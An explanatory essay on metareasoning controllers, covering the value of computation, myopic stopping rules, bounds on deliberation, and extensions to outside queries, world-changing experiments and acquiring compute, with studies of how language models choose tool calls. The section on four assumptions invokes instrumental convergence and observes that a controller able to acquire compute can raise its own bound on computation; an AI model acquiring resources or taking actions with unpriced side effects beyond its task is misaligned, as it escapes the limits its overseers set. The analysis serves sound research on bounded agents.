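# Metareasoning controllers that can query outside sources, run experiments and acquire compute

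## How a controller chooses computations and when it stops

Metareasoning is deciding which computations to perform before a decision, and when to stop, by weighing their expected benefit against the time and other resources they use. For example, a chess program playing on a clock makes an object-level decision when it chooses a move, because the move takes effect in the world and affects the outcome of the game. It makes metalevel decisions when it chooses which lines of play to examine and for how long. The part of a system that makes metalevel decisions is its controller, a policy that uses the results so far to either pick the next computation or stop so that the system can make the object-level decision.

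Under textbook decision theory, an agent should take the action with the highest expected utility (the benefit averaged over possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability), regardless of the time and computation needed to find that action. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, mention a chess program that always finds the right move eventually but may take 10^50 times too long. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, give the example of an emergency manager who has to decide which cities to evacuate as a tornado approaches. Each simulation of the damage to one city uses up some of her limited time, so she cannot run them all and has to choose which cities to simulate and when to stop and give the order.

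### Where the theory comes from

The theory grew out of decision analysis. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces it to Ronald Howard's 1966 information value theory, which defined the value of learning a fact before making a choice as the average improvement in that choice. In 1968 James Matheson applied the same reasoning to computation, since calculating also takes resources and yields information, and I. J. Good independently proposed it as a way to guide search in chess. Good later coined the term "type II rationality" for maximising expected utility while accounting for the time and effort of deliberation. Eric Horvitz worked on the problem in medicine in the 1980s, and Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave it a sequential form, in which the result of one computation can change which computation is worth doing next. Their Othello program, described in *On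 Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989), comfortably beat a conventional alpha-beta search that scored positions in the same way, while examining far fewer positions.

*Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 1987) illustrates the basic trade-off with a system in an intensive-care unit. The system has to estimate the probability that a patient has some condition, because the answer determines whether to start a costly treatment. It uses random simulation, so its estimate gets more precise the longer it runs. But the patient is gasping for breath, and an answer of any given precision is worth less the later it arrives. Multiplying the value of precision by the discount for delay gives a net value that rises, peaks and then falls. The system should stop at the peak, even though further simulation would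 still sharpen the estimate. If the patient gets worse, the answer loses value faster, and a cruder method that improves faster at the start becomes the better choice. Horvitz drew the curves for this example by hand rather than from measurements, but the argument depends only on their shapes.

De Sabbata and colleagues use the same accounting to train language models, as *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) describes. Their method rewards a model for how much its written reasoning raises the likelihood of the correct answer, minus a penalty for each token (roughly, a word fragment) of that reasoning. Models trained this way learned to reason briefly on easy problems and at length on hard ones.

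### The metalevel decision process

Hay and colleagues cast the controller's problem as a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice under uncertainty. Such a process consists of states, the actions open in each state, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward for each move. Usually it describes an environment. Here it describes the reasoning itself:

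- A state is the list of results that the controller has obtained so far. This list fixes the belief state: what the controller currently takes to be probable.
- The actions are the computations still available, plus one special action, which is to stop.
- A computation leads to a new state, with one more result on the list. The probability of each possible result comes from the current belief state.
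- Every computation costs a fixed amount c. Stopping pays the expected utility of whichever option looks best in the belief state at that moment.

The sum of these terms is the value of a policy, which equals the expected utility of the option it finally selects minus c times the expected number of computations. The objective includes no separate reward for gathering information or doing more computation.

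In the simplest case, each option has an unknown success rate, and each computation simulates one use of one option. The belief state is then a count of simulated successes and failures for each option. If the controller initially considers every success rate equally likely, its estimate for an option with s successes and f failures is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), which is also the probability it assigns to the next simulation of that option succeeding.

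Many game-playing programs choose which moves to simulate using rules for the bandit problem, a similar problem in which a gambler chooses among several slot machines. Hay and colleagues think this is a mistake. Each pull wins or loses the gambler money, so a good bandit rule steers away from machines that look poor, but simulating a bad move does no more harm than simulating a good one. Bandit rules also don't specify when to stop, because they assume an endless series of pulls. Hay and colleagues replaced the bandit rule at the first step of a Go program's search with one based on the value of information, and let the program save unused simulations for later moves. The modified program won up to 64% of its games against the original on a small board, at 10,000 simulations per move.

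The reward for stopping is an expectation under the controller's own beliefs. If those beliefs are overconfident, the controller stops too soon by any outside standard, even though it follows its objective perfectly.

### What a computation is worth

The value of computation is the expected improvement in the final decision from computing further, minus the cost of doing so. The optimal controller computes while some available computation has positive value, and otherwise stops.

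The value of a computation, before subtracting its cost, is never negative. Tuisov (2026) proves this in *Search as Computation Allocation* by noting that the controller can always ignore the result and take the option it would have taken anyway, so on average it cannot end up worse off. The value is zero when no possible result would change the choice, so a computation can be informative and still have no value. Tuisov constructs problems in which a controller that always picks the most informative computation gains an arbitrarily small fraction of the available value, because it distinguishes between possibilities that barely affect the decision.

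The value of a computation also depends on the other options available. Hay and colleagues give an example with three options. The first is worth either −1.5 or 1.5, the second is worth either 0.25 or 1.75 (with equal chances in both cases), and the third is a fallback of known value. The controller can find out exactly what the first or second option is worth, but each check subtracts 0.2 from its payoff. If the fallback is worth 0 and the controller continues optimally after its first check, starting with the first option yields 1.05 on average and starting with the second yields 1.01. If the fallback is worth 1, the averages are 1.14 and 1.20, so it is better to start with the second. The best first check changes even though neither uncertain option has, so no scoring rule that rates each option's computations in isolation can be optimal in general.

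All this assumes that the controller can calculate the value of computation. An exact calculation would have to consider every way the deliberation might continue. Russell and Subramanian observe that the metalevel problem is often harder than the problem it is supposed to help solve. Horvitz adds that if the controller's own effort also needs controlling, the result is a regress that someone has to end with a rule of thumb. The optimal policy therefore serves mostly as a standard for comparison, and working controllers approximate it.

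The most common approximation is the myopic policy, which values each computation as if it were the last one before the decision. It needs to look only one step ahead, and it remains in use. *DeepJEPA* (2026) applies the idea inside a world model, a network that predicts how an environment will respond to actions. The model can refine each prediction up to four times, and the one-step rule says to refine again only if the expected gain to the planner exceeds a fixed price. (In operation, a trained component predicts the gain in accuracy and compares that with a threshold.)

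The myopic policy tends to stop too early, because it can take more than one computation to change a decision. In another example from Hay and colleagues, one option succeeds half the time. The other succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability, and the controller can simulate it. Suppose the first simulation succeeds. The uncertain option's estimated success rate is then 5/9, which puts it ahead. One more simulation would give the controller no reason to switch, because a success would widen the lead and a failure would only bring the two options level. The myopic value is therefore zero before any penalty for simulating, and the myopic policy stops however small that penalty is. But two failures in a row would make switching worthwhile, and that possibility makes further simulation worth about 0.012 before the penalty. The optimal policy continues if the penalty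 is small enough.

The tornado problem has the same structure. Failing to evacuate a city that the storm hits is so harmful that one reassuring simulation cannot justify calling off the evacuation, though two or three might. A myopic manager assigns no value to the first simulation because it would not change the decision on its own, so the manager runs none.

A controller should compare the value of stopping now with the value of stopping at the best later point, minus the cost of getting there. *Learning When to Think* (2026) derives this rule for a network that can process an input repeatedly before acting. The rule leaves out the cost of computation already done. A myopic policy, which considers only the gain from the next step, is enough only when the problem has a special structure. Callaway and colleagues note that it is optimal under diminishing returns, where each computation improves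 the decision by less than the one before.

How much a controller loses by being myopic depends on the problem. Callaway and colleagues measured the loss on a task in which the controller can gather up to 29 pieces of evidence before predicting one of two outcomes, winning 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong. They trained a controller to blend the myopic value with an upper estimate of the value of further computation. It beat the myopic policy by between 7% and 36% whenever the penalty for each piece of evidence was low enough that the optimal policy gathered more than one. Russell and Wefald won their Othello games with the single-step assumption, although they showed in the same paper that it is untenable in general. Hay and colleagues prove that the optimal policy computes wherever the myopic policy does, so the myopic policy may stop too early but never continues when it should have stopped.

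### A ceiling on the number of computations

The value of perfect information is how much better the decision would be, on average, if the controller knew the relevant facts for certain. No amount of computing can improve the decision by more than that. Hay and colleagues turn this into a limit on how long an optimal controller computes. Write N for the number of computations, E[N] for its expected value and VPI for the value of perfect information at the start. Then:

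E[N] ≤ VPI / c

An optimal controller does at least as well as one that stops immediately, since stopping immediately is one of the policies it could follow. Its average spending, c times E[N], therefore cannot exceed the average improvement in its decision, which in turn cannot exceed the value of perfect information. Dividing by c gives the bound on E[N].

The ceiling depends only on what is at stake in this decision and on the penalty for each step. The number of computations available, their quality and the order in which they become available don't affect it.

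The bound limits only the average across runs. Hay and colleagues show that a sensible controller can sometimes use more computation on a decision than the decision is worth. In their example with the uncertain option, a success followed by a failure returns the controller to where it began. If simulating was worthwhile then, it is worthwhile again, because the computation already used can't be recovered. Such cancellations can repeat any number of times. The probability of a long run falls exponentially with its length, and the controller eventually stops with probability one, but no fixed number of steps is guaranteed to be enough.

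In some problems, there is a hard limit on how many simulations the optimal controller runs. When it chooses between one option of known value and one whose success rate could be anything from 0 to 1, it never runs more than 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, where c is the utility lost per simulation. If c is 0.01, the limit is 22.

### The two-answer example

In a simple numerical example, a controller has to choose one of two answers. The right answer scores 1 and the wrong one scores 0, so a guess scores 0.5 on average. Each computation subtracts 0.1 from the score. It reveals the right answer with probability 0.5, and otherwise reveals nothing.

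There are only two belief states: either the controller knows the answer, or it is exactly as ignorant as at the start. Once it knows, further computation is worth nothing and it should stop. While it does not know, let V be the value of computing until the question is settled. One step costs 0.1, then with probability 0.5 the controller collects 1, and with probability 0.5 it is back where it was, facing V again:

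V = −0.1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × V

This gives V = 0.8, well above the 0.5 for guessing. The controller needs 2 steps on average, at a cost of 0.2. Giving up early is worse, as the policies in between show:

| Policy | Average number of computations | Chance of a right answer | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess at once | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| At most one computation, then answer | 1 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| At most two | 1.5 | 0.875 | 0.725 |
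| At most three | 1.75 | 0.9375 | 0.7625 |
| Compute until settled | 2 | 1 | 0.80 |

Perfect information would raise the value of the decision from 0.5 to 1, a gain of 0.5. Each step carries a penalty of 0.1, so the upper bound on the average number of steps is 0.5/0.1 = 5. The controller takes 2 on average. The penalty for the other 3 steps would total 0.3, which equals the controller's net gain over guessing. As the penalty per step rises, both the net gain and the gap between the bound and the actual average shrink. The bound falls to 2 as the penalty approaches 0.25, which closes the gap. Above 0.25, the controller should not compute.

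Individual runs can still run long. One in 32 takes more than 5 steps, and one in 1,024 takes more than 10, by which point the total penalty for computing exceeds the value of the right answer. The controller should still continue, because further computing is worth 0.8 and a guess is worth 0.5, just as at the beginning. A single long run therefore doesn't show that the controller is broken. But an average of 8 steps over thousands of questions would show that it isn't optimising this objective, because no controller that does can average more than 5. Either its penalty per step is lower than 0.1, or its objective includes something other than the answer to the current question.

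The myopic policy works well in this example. A single step raises the expected value of the answer by 0.25 and carries a penalty of 0.1, so the policy takes it. If the step fails, the next one has the same expected benefit and penalty, so the policy continues. The policy would fail if the answer required two computations and neither revealed anything alone. Doing both would still be worth 0.8, but the first has a penalty of 0.1 and no benefit by itself, so the policy would guess instead of computing.

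### Four assumptions that keep the controller facing inward

A controller is inward-facing if its only actions are stopping and computing on information it already holds. The controller in the two-answer example is inward-facing because of four assumptions: all its evidence comes from inside the machine, a step changes only its beliefs, the penalty for a computation is fixed, and the process ends with one decision. These assumptions matter because of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents are likely to pursue some means, such as resources and information, whatever their final goals, because those means serve a wide range of goals. Outward actions reach beyond the machine, and each of the three kinds (queries, experiments and acquisitions of compute) violates a different part of these assumptions.

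A controller that can query outside sources no longer gets all its evidence from inside the machine, but the mathematics barely changes. Hay and colleagues point out that in the older statistical version of their problem the evidence might be physical samples from a batch of products, and the same formulas cover it. Consul, Heindrich and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning*, study human planning by having people pay a fee for each click that uncovers a reward on a map, and they treat each click as one step of thought. The equations represent a click, a sample and a simulation in the same way, as a cost and a set of possible results. A controller's designer therefore has to track the difference between outside queries and internal computation separately. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) does this for agents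 that operate graphical interfaces. It adopts the cost-benefit view from metareasoning but does not count every tool call as a metalevel computation.

An experiment can change the outside world, so the assumption that a step changes only beliefs no longer holds. Callaway and colleagues explicitly assume that computations have no external effects, so the only immediate reward from a computation is its negative cost. Tuisov limits the theory to settings where no intermediate action changes the outside world. The proof that a computation cannot hurt, before counting its cost, depends on this assumption because a controller can ignore an unhelpful result but not a change its experiment has made to the world.

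The cost of computation, c, is no longer fixed when a controller can acquire compute, that is, take an action that gives it more computation than it started with or lowers the cost of computation. Hay and colleagues call the fixed cost a simplification, and much other work relaxes it. In Horvitz's intensive-care unit, the cost of a minute depends on the patient's state. Tuisov lets the cost of a step depend on earlier steps, so one computation might lower the cost of later ones. But any such saving serves only the decision at hand and comes from the machine the controller already has, whereas the whole purpose of obtaining hardware is to change c. Because c is the denominator of the upper bound on computation, a controller that can lower c can raise its own bound.

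Existing work has the most trouble with the remaining assumption, that the process ends with one decision. Go programs often reuse simulations from one move when they consider the next, so a simulation can be worth more than it contributes to the current move. Hay and colleagues say that accounting for this would take a nontrivial extension of the theory, and they work around it by carrying unused simulations forward at an estimated value. Russell and Subramanian argue that optimising deliberation amounts to designing the best possible program only when the program faces a single decision in a single situation. More recent work looks beyond a single decision from the start. *When to Plan* (2026) treats the allocation of computation as a problem that runs through a whole episode of acting. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) contrasts computation that improves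 the output of a fixed model with a resource-intensive action that widens the set of hypotheses available to the learner and benefits it for all the time remaining. Acquiring hardware resembles the second, because a processor that the controller obtains for one question is usually still there for the next. Acquiring compute therefore often violates the single-decision assumption as well as the assumption of a fixed price. The processor's value then depends on the horizon, the number of later decisions that count in the controller's objective.

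## Adding queries to outside sources

Suppose the controller in the two-answer example can also ask an outside source for the answer. The metalevel decision process already covers physical samples as well as simulations, so it doesn't need to be extended to include queries. A query is one more step the controller can take, with a price in place of the cost of computation.

The ceiling from the value of perfect information also still holds. When steps have different costs, it applies to their total cost, so an optimal controller's computations and queries cannot cost more on average than the value of perfect information, which is 0.5 in the example. The controller could therefore average at most 5 computations at 0.1 each, or 50 queries at 0.01 each. Anyone auditing such a controller should add up the costs, because the number of steps means little on its own.

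An outside source may hold facts that no computation could derive, and it may be wrong or slow. The existing equations can account for all of this, but not for the possibility that the source notices the question and reacts to it.

### What a source is worth

Let q be the cost of querying a source that always gives the right answer. Querying is worth 1 − q and computing is worth 0.8, so the controller should query if q is below 0.2, the average cost of computing the answer (two steps at 0.1 each). It gains nothing by computing once and querying only if that fails. A failed computation provides no new information, so if querying wasn't worthwhile at the start, it still isn't, and if it was, the controller should have queried immediately.

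The threshold depends on the question's difficulty. If each computation reduces utility by 0.1 and reveals the answer with probability p, computing until the answer is revealed reduces utility by 0.1/p on average. The controller should accept up to that reduction to query a perfect source, but never more than 0.5, because guessing immediately already has an expected utility of 0.5.

| Chance that one computation reveals the answer | Average cost of computing the answer | Best option without the source | Highest price worth paying for a perfect source |
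|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | Compute, worth 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | Compute, worth 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | Guess, worth 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | No amount is enough | Guess, worth 0.5 | 0.5 |

When no computation can reveal the answer, querying the source has the full value of perfect information. No machine, however fast, can work out facts such as this morning's exchange rate or the contents of a patient's file by reasoning alone.

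Counting external tools can overstate how many queries return facts that computation could not derive. In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) sorted about 27,900 software tools by whether a language model could replace them with its own abilities. They counted a tool as external if it met any of six criteria: it changes something, supplies real-time data, reads private data, handles more data than the model can take in, performs complex calculations, or works with a medium that the model can't process. About 95% of the tools met at least one. But only the criteria for real-time and private data clearly involve facts that computation could not derive. The controller could do a complex calculation itself given enough time, so it should compare the resources needed for the query with those needed for the calculation.

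Real sources also make mistakes. A source that is right 95% of the time and costs 0.1 is worth 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85, which still beats computing at 0.8. The controller should then act on the answer without checking it, because computing until certain would cost another 0.2 on average to remove a 5% chance of error. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, write the same comparison as a general rule for language models. The model should call a tool if and only if:

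P(right with tool) − P(right without) > (λ/R) × (cost with tool − cost without)

Here R is the value of a right answer and λ is the weight on costs. With both equal to 1, the 95% source lowers the chance of a right answer by 0.05 and the cost by 0.1, so the condition holds. The controller accepts slightly lower accuracy because the computation it saves is worth more.

After the same deduction for asking, a source that is right 85% of the time is worth only 0.75, and the controller should compute instead. The myopic policy asks, because the net gain is 0.25 from asking and only 0.15 from one computation. It then stops, because one more computation would add only 0.075 to the expected score and deduct 0.1. The earlier point that a myopic controller never continues when it should have stopped doesn't rule out this error, which is in the choice of step.

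A source that is right 80% of the time or less is worthless in this example, even if it is free, because the controller would still be unsure enough to compute the answer after consulting it. Two such sources can be worth consulting together. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree 68% of the time, and when they agree they are right 94% of the time. The controller can then act on their answer when they agree and compute when they disagree. This plan is worth 0.896 before fees, so the controller should pay up to 0.048 for each source. If both sources copied their answer from the same page, their agreement would add no evidence, and the pair would be worthless.

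All of this depends on the controller knowing how reliable its sources are. If it believes a source is right 95% of the time and the true figure is 70%, then after subtracting 0.1 for the query, it will expect a net value of 0.85 but get 0.60 on average. It cannot correct this error within a single decision.

Delay matters when computations are penalized for the time they take. Suppose a perfect source takes as long to reply as two computations. If the controller sits idle while it waits, the penalty for the delay is 0.2, the same as for computing the answer, so the source is not worth any fee. But the processor is free during a query, so the controller can keep computing. It then has a 50% chance of finishing after one step and never needs more than two. The average delay falls to 1.5 steps, the plan is worth 0.85 before the fee, and the source is worth a fee of up to 0.05. To plan this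 way, the controller must track the time and any outstanding query. Hay and colleagues mention the necessary extension, which is to represent a deadline or a budget by including the time, or the total spent so far, in the state.

### Asking only when reasoning cannot suffice

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that an agent should call an external tool only when it cannot complete the task reliably by reasoning over the information in its context, rather than deciding by price. In their framework, the Theory of Agent, reasoning and acting are alternative tools for gaining knowledge. Internal tools rearrange information the agent already has, while external tools bring in new information or change something in the environment. At each step, the agent chooses which kind to use on the remaining uncertainty.

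For any given agent, Wang and colleagues define an internal task set, the tasks that it can complete reliably by reasoning alone, and a world task set, all the tasks that are solvable given suitable interaction with the environment. The knowledge boundary separates the internal task set from the rest. It differs from agent to agent, and it can shift during a task as useful results accumulate in the context. The agent cannot observe the boundary directly, so it estimates the probability p that it would succeed without external tools and compares this with a threshold α between 0 and 1:

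- If p ≥ α, reason internally.
- If p < α, call an external tool.

The threshold can reflect tolerance for risk or limits on deployment, but Wang and colleagues say explicitly that they do not defend the rule as minimising cost or delay.

In the two-answer example, computing always finds the answer eventually, so p is 1 and a controller following this rule never asks, whatever α is. If a perfect source charges 0.05, the controller gets 0.8 by following the rule but could have had 0.95 by asking. The rule can also make the controller ask when guessing would be better. If no computation can reveal the answer, p is 0.5, the value of a guess, and the controller asks whenever α is above 0.5. A perfect source that charges 0.6 would then leave it with 0.4, compared with 0.5 from guessing.

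Adjusting α doesn't fix the rule. The cost rule is equivalent to a threshold of r − q + k, where r is the source's reliability, q its price and k the cost of reasoning. For the perfect source at 0.05, the threshold is 1 − 0.05 + 0.2 = 1.15, which is above 1, the highest value α can take. If the controller were limited to three computations, however, its chance of a right answer would be 0.9375, which is below an α of 0.95, so it should ask. But setting such a limit already requires a judgement about what reasoning costs.

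Wang and colleagues support their rule with a claim about "epistemic effort", the informational work that a task demands. They define the required effort as the lowest total of internal and external effort with which any policy could complete the task, and they conclude that tools only shift effort between internal and external. This does not follow, because a minimum is only a lower bound, and one policy can use far more total effort than another. They also give no unit for comparing an hour of reasoning with a lookup.

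Wang and colleagues make a better argument about learning. If training rewards only correct answers and a tool reliably supplies them, the agent gets little practice at reasoning, and its reasoning stops improving. A cost-based controller can account for this by lengthening its horizon. In the example with the source at 0.05, reasoning costs 0.15 more than asking, so it is the better choice if the practice will save more than 0.15 on later questions. This is possible only if the system keeps learning. A deployed language model with fixed weights gains nothing from the practice, and its developers could have provided practice during training by removing the tools. Wang and colleagues derive the stagnation from how training works and do not measure it.

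### How well language models choose

Language models that can call tools often face this choice, and several groups have measured how well they make it. Most of the studies treat anything outside the model's own weights and context as external, including a calculator running on the same machine. For a controller, using a local calculator is another computation, so the web search results bear more directly on outside queries. The calculator results still show whether models weigh a step's benefit against the resources it uses at all.

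Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, tested six open models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on three tasks with web search and three with a calculator. Each model answered every question without the tool, with a compulsory call, and with a free choice. Comparing the tool-free answer with the compulsory-call answer shows whether the tool helped on that question. In one task the models had to describe 500 entities taken from real chat logs, and another language model scored the factual accuracy of the descriptions. Four of the seven models illustrate the range (the percentages are the share of questions on which the model searched):

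| Model | Never searching | Always searching | Model's own choice | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

Of Mistral and Llama, one never searched and the other always did, so neither really chose when to search. GPT-5.5 searched about as often as it should have, but on the wrong questions, and it scored no better than if it had never searched. The hindsight column exaggerates how much better a model could do. It uses the higher of two scores on each question, chosen after both are known, so it also includes any luck in the scoring, in the search results and, for GPT-5.5, in the random sampling of answers.

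Tool calls sometimes made answers worse. GPT-OSS-120B described 150 of the entities accurately without searching, and forcing it to search lowered its score on 48 of them. Searching helped on 154 of the other 350. Llama 3.2 3B called the calculator on 97% of arithmetic word problems with large numbers and scored 0.02. It scored 0.14 when Wu and colleagues allowed it to call the calculator on only 20% of the problems.

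Querying an outside source can make a language model's answer worse. In theory, a controller can always ignore an unhelpful result, but a language model can't simply ignore a misleading search result, because the text becomes part of the context from which it generates the answer. A designer who uses a language model as a controller should allow for this risk as well as the risk of wasting the query fee.

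Zeng and colleagues found the same harm in mathematics, where the tool was a Python interpreter. They tested 16 models on school-level word problems and classed a problem as easy for a model if it solved the problem at least half the time without the tool. The models still averaged 0.93 calls per problem on the easy problems, and called hardly more often on the difficult ones. Having the tool available lowered accuracy on the easy problems by an average of 6.8 percentage points for leading commercial models and 14.5 points for general-purpose open models. Some of this drop is an artefact, because Zeng and colleagues used the same unaided scores both to select the easy problems and as the baseline, so a rerun without the tool would probably also have scored a little lower. That can't explain the largest drops, such as Llama 3.2 3B's fall from 89% to 39%.

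Zeng and colleagues attribute part of the overuse to training. If the reward depends only on the final answer, λ in their rule is zero, and any improvement in accuracy, however small, justifies a call. During such training, a model with 7 billion parameters went from 2.2 to 6.8 calls per problem. Zeng and colleagues then continued training with a penalty of 0.05 for each call. Across three sets of problems, the average was 1.7 calls, compared with 5.1 after training on outcomes alone, and average accuracy changed by only about a point. On the school-level problems, calls fell from 2.2 to 0.3 with no loss of accuracy. Penalising calls during training therefore reduced their use, as the theory predicts. Heavy tool use may have affected the model's own reasoning, but the model could still solve easy problems mostly unaided once calls were penalised.

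Mentioning price in the prompt works less well. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, told six models that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly. On tasks the models could mostly do unaided, they made 0.55 fewer calls per task and lost 6.3 points of accuracy. On tasks they could almost never do without a tool, they made 0.35 fewer calls and lost 11.1 points. The instruction suppressed necessary calls along with unnecessary ones. However, it gave no figure for the price of a call or the value of a right answer, so even an ideal controller could not have worked out how many calls to give up.

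A model that chooses poorly may have no information about when it needs help, or may have the information and not use it. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these explanations in four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models had a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for 817 factual questions. Cheng and colleagues counted a tool as necessary if the model failed at least once in ten attempts without it. By this standard, the models made the wrong choice on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions.

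Cheng and colleagues then trained two probes, which are simple linear classifiers, on a model's internal activations. One predicted whether the tool was necessary, and the other predicted whether the model would call it. In most of the wrong choices, the activations correctly indicated whether the tool was necessary, but the model did the opposite. At the point where the model produces its next word, the patterns that predicted necessity were nearly unrelated to those that predicted a call. When they used the necessity probe to force or block the call, wrong choices by one model, Qwen3-8B, fell from 41.6% to 9.4% on arithmetic and from 30.5% to 19.9% on factual questions.

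Cheng and colleagues use a strict standard for necessity, however. A model that succeeds nine times in ten is right not to call if the call costs more than a tenth of what a correct answer is worth, but they would count that as an error. Their mismatch rates therefore don't measure how often models make bad decisions under the cost rule. A successful probe also shows only that researchers can extract the information, not that the model could have used it without help. The finding that the information is present looks solid, though, because Sun and colleagues independently decoded it from six models with up to 70 billion parameters.

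Asking newer models directly whether they need a tool reveals a similar gap. Li and colleagues gave 18 models 398 tasks that, by their six criteria, required no external tool. GPT-5.5 judged that it needed no tool on 68% of these tasks but refrained from calling one on only 33%. It still completed 87% of the tasks correctly, so most of its needless calls wasted money and time but didn't stop it from completing the task. The gap ran the other way for the older GPT-4o, which judged that it needed no tool on 24% of the tasks and refrained on 46%.

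The cost rule requires estimating both whether a model needs help and whether the tool would improve its answer, and need seems to be easier to estimate. Wu and colleagues trained classifiers on activations to predict both. Need was fairly predictable, but improvement was much harder to predict because it also depends on what the tool will return and what the model will do with it. This is a practical advantage for Wang and colleagues' threshold, which requires only an estimate of the agent's own ability. If queries all cost about the same and the source is good, ranking questions by need may approximate the cost rule well enough. With searches limited to 40% of the entity questions, choosing the questions with the highest predicted need did at least as well as the models' own choices for all six open models. But the method assumes that a tool helps whenever a model needs help. On the arithmetic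 word problems, it led Mistral to call the calculator far more often, and Mistral's score dropped from 0.51 to 0.43.

Wu and colleagues also measure a tool's benefit only by the change in score, so a tool can't benefit a model that would have answered correctly anyway. The perfect source in the two-answer example would count as useless because computing also always reaches the right answer eventually, even though the source saves the controller 0.2 in computation. To judge a controller by the cost rule, one has to record both whether each query improved the answer and how much reasoning it replaced.

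### Sources that react to the question

A query fits the theory as long as asking it changes only the controller's beliefs. A useful test is whether the question would change how anyone or anything outside the machine behaves.

Reading a fixed archive, such as a downloaded encyclopedia, passes this test because reading the pages doesn't change them. The archive may be out of date or wrong, and searching it takes time, but the controller can account for these problems through reliability and delay. In the theory, reading a fixed archive is therefore a computation that uses somebody else's data.

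A live search engine is usually much like an archive, but its operator can log the query and learn what the controller is working on. A ticket seller's website might raise a fare after repeated searches for the same flight. A single query may have a negligible effect, but a controller that makes thousands of them, or makes them on a sensitive subject, can no longer assume that nobody is paying attention.

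Asking a person is even less like running a computation, because the question can change what the person does. The emergency manager in the tornado example can simulate the storm's damage to a city as often as time allows without anyone there knowing. If she phones the mayor to ask how many residents would need transport, the mayor may reasonably conclude that an evacuation is coming and start one, or warn relatives, who will warn others. She gets her answer, but the roads may already be filling up, and the mayor's reaction may have changed the number of residents who need transport.

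This reaction is an unpriced effect if the controller's cost doesn't include it. In the two-answer example, asking a person who always knows the answer and charges 0.1 appears to be worth 0.9. If the person's reactions to being asked do harm worth 0.15 on average, the true value is 0.75, and the controller should have computed the answer. A controller that counts only the fee will ask every time. Making the controller generally reluctant to call tools, as Wang and colleagues recommend, would prevent some of this harm, but it would discourage reading the encyclopedia as much as phoning the mayor.

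## Adding experiments that change the world

When the emergency manager phones the mayor, she only wants a number, though her question may start an evacuation as a side effect. An experiment is an action that a controller takes to get information and that also changes something outside the machine. Often the change itself produces the information. For example, an engineer can find out precisely how much a beam will bear by adding weight until it breaks, but then she can no longer use the beam.

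The metalevel decision process can represent what the engineer learns, because its states are lists of results. It cannot represent the broken beam.

### Epistemic and pragmatic actions

Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, call a physical action pragmatic if its main function is to bring an agent physically closer to its goal, and epistemic if its main function is to improve the agent's thinking by reducing memory use, mental steps or the chance of error. They studied people playing Tetris, a video game in which players turn and shift falling shapes to fill rows. Before dropping a shape from high up, players sometimes moved it to the nearest wall and back, which wastes time if the only aim is to place the shape. Kirsh and Maglio explain this as a check, in which the player counts squares from the wall to confirm the column. The average drop was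 from 13 to 16 squares up, depending on the player's skill, but from 19 or 20 squares up after this manoeuvre, so players checked when the column was hardest to judge and they had time to spare.

Kirsh and Maglio also thought that experts make more of these moves than novices do. Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray dispute this in *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise* (2011), but the distinction doesn't depend on who is right.

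A planner whose states describe only the physical game would assign no value to moving a Tetris shape to the wall and back, since the shape ends up in the column where it started. Kirsh and Maglio therefore propose states with a physical part and an informational part, so that an action can be valuable for its effect on either. A controller that runs experiments needs both parts, but the metalevel decision process has only the informational one. The controller also can't assume, as Tetris players can, that an action always has the same local effect, with no hidden causes or interference from other agents.

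Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026), in *Before Agents Decide*, apply the idea to agents built on language models. They distinguish acquiring evidence (searching or asking), transforming existing evidence (sorting or redrawing it), and probing, which creates a response or comparison that did not exist before. Acquiring evidence is mostly querying, and transforming it is mostly computation. Probing includes experiments, but some probes are only computation. In one such example, a system generates and compares matched images of patients who differ in apparent demographic group but not in signs of pain, in order to audit judgements for bias. In another example of probing, an agent wires an unknown material into a circuit to find out whether it conducts. The laboratory is simulated, but in a real one this would be an experiment.

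Liu and colleagues point out that nobody can tell an action's purpose just by observing it. They want agents to log the pending decision, the evidence before and after each action, and the change in evidence that the agent expected. That would help an auditor, but an action's effects matter more than its purpose when deciding how much to penalize it. *Learning Action Models* (2015), a logic paper, separates epistemic effects, which change what agents believe, from ontic effects, which change the facts, and allows one action to have both. For example, a shop that raises a price to see how many customers leave also changes its takings that week, and the customers pay the same amount whether the manager calls it a test or a business decision. A designer should therefore list what each action could reveal and what it would change, and include the change in the penalty even when the controller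 only wanted the information.

### Real trials and simulated trials

Bandit rules work badly for choosing simulations because they avoid poor options, even though simulating those options would do no harm. Using a rule designed for simulations to choose real trials is more dangerous.

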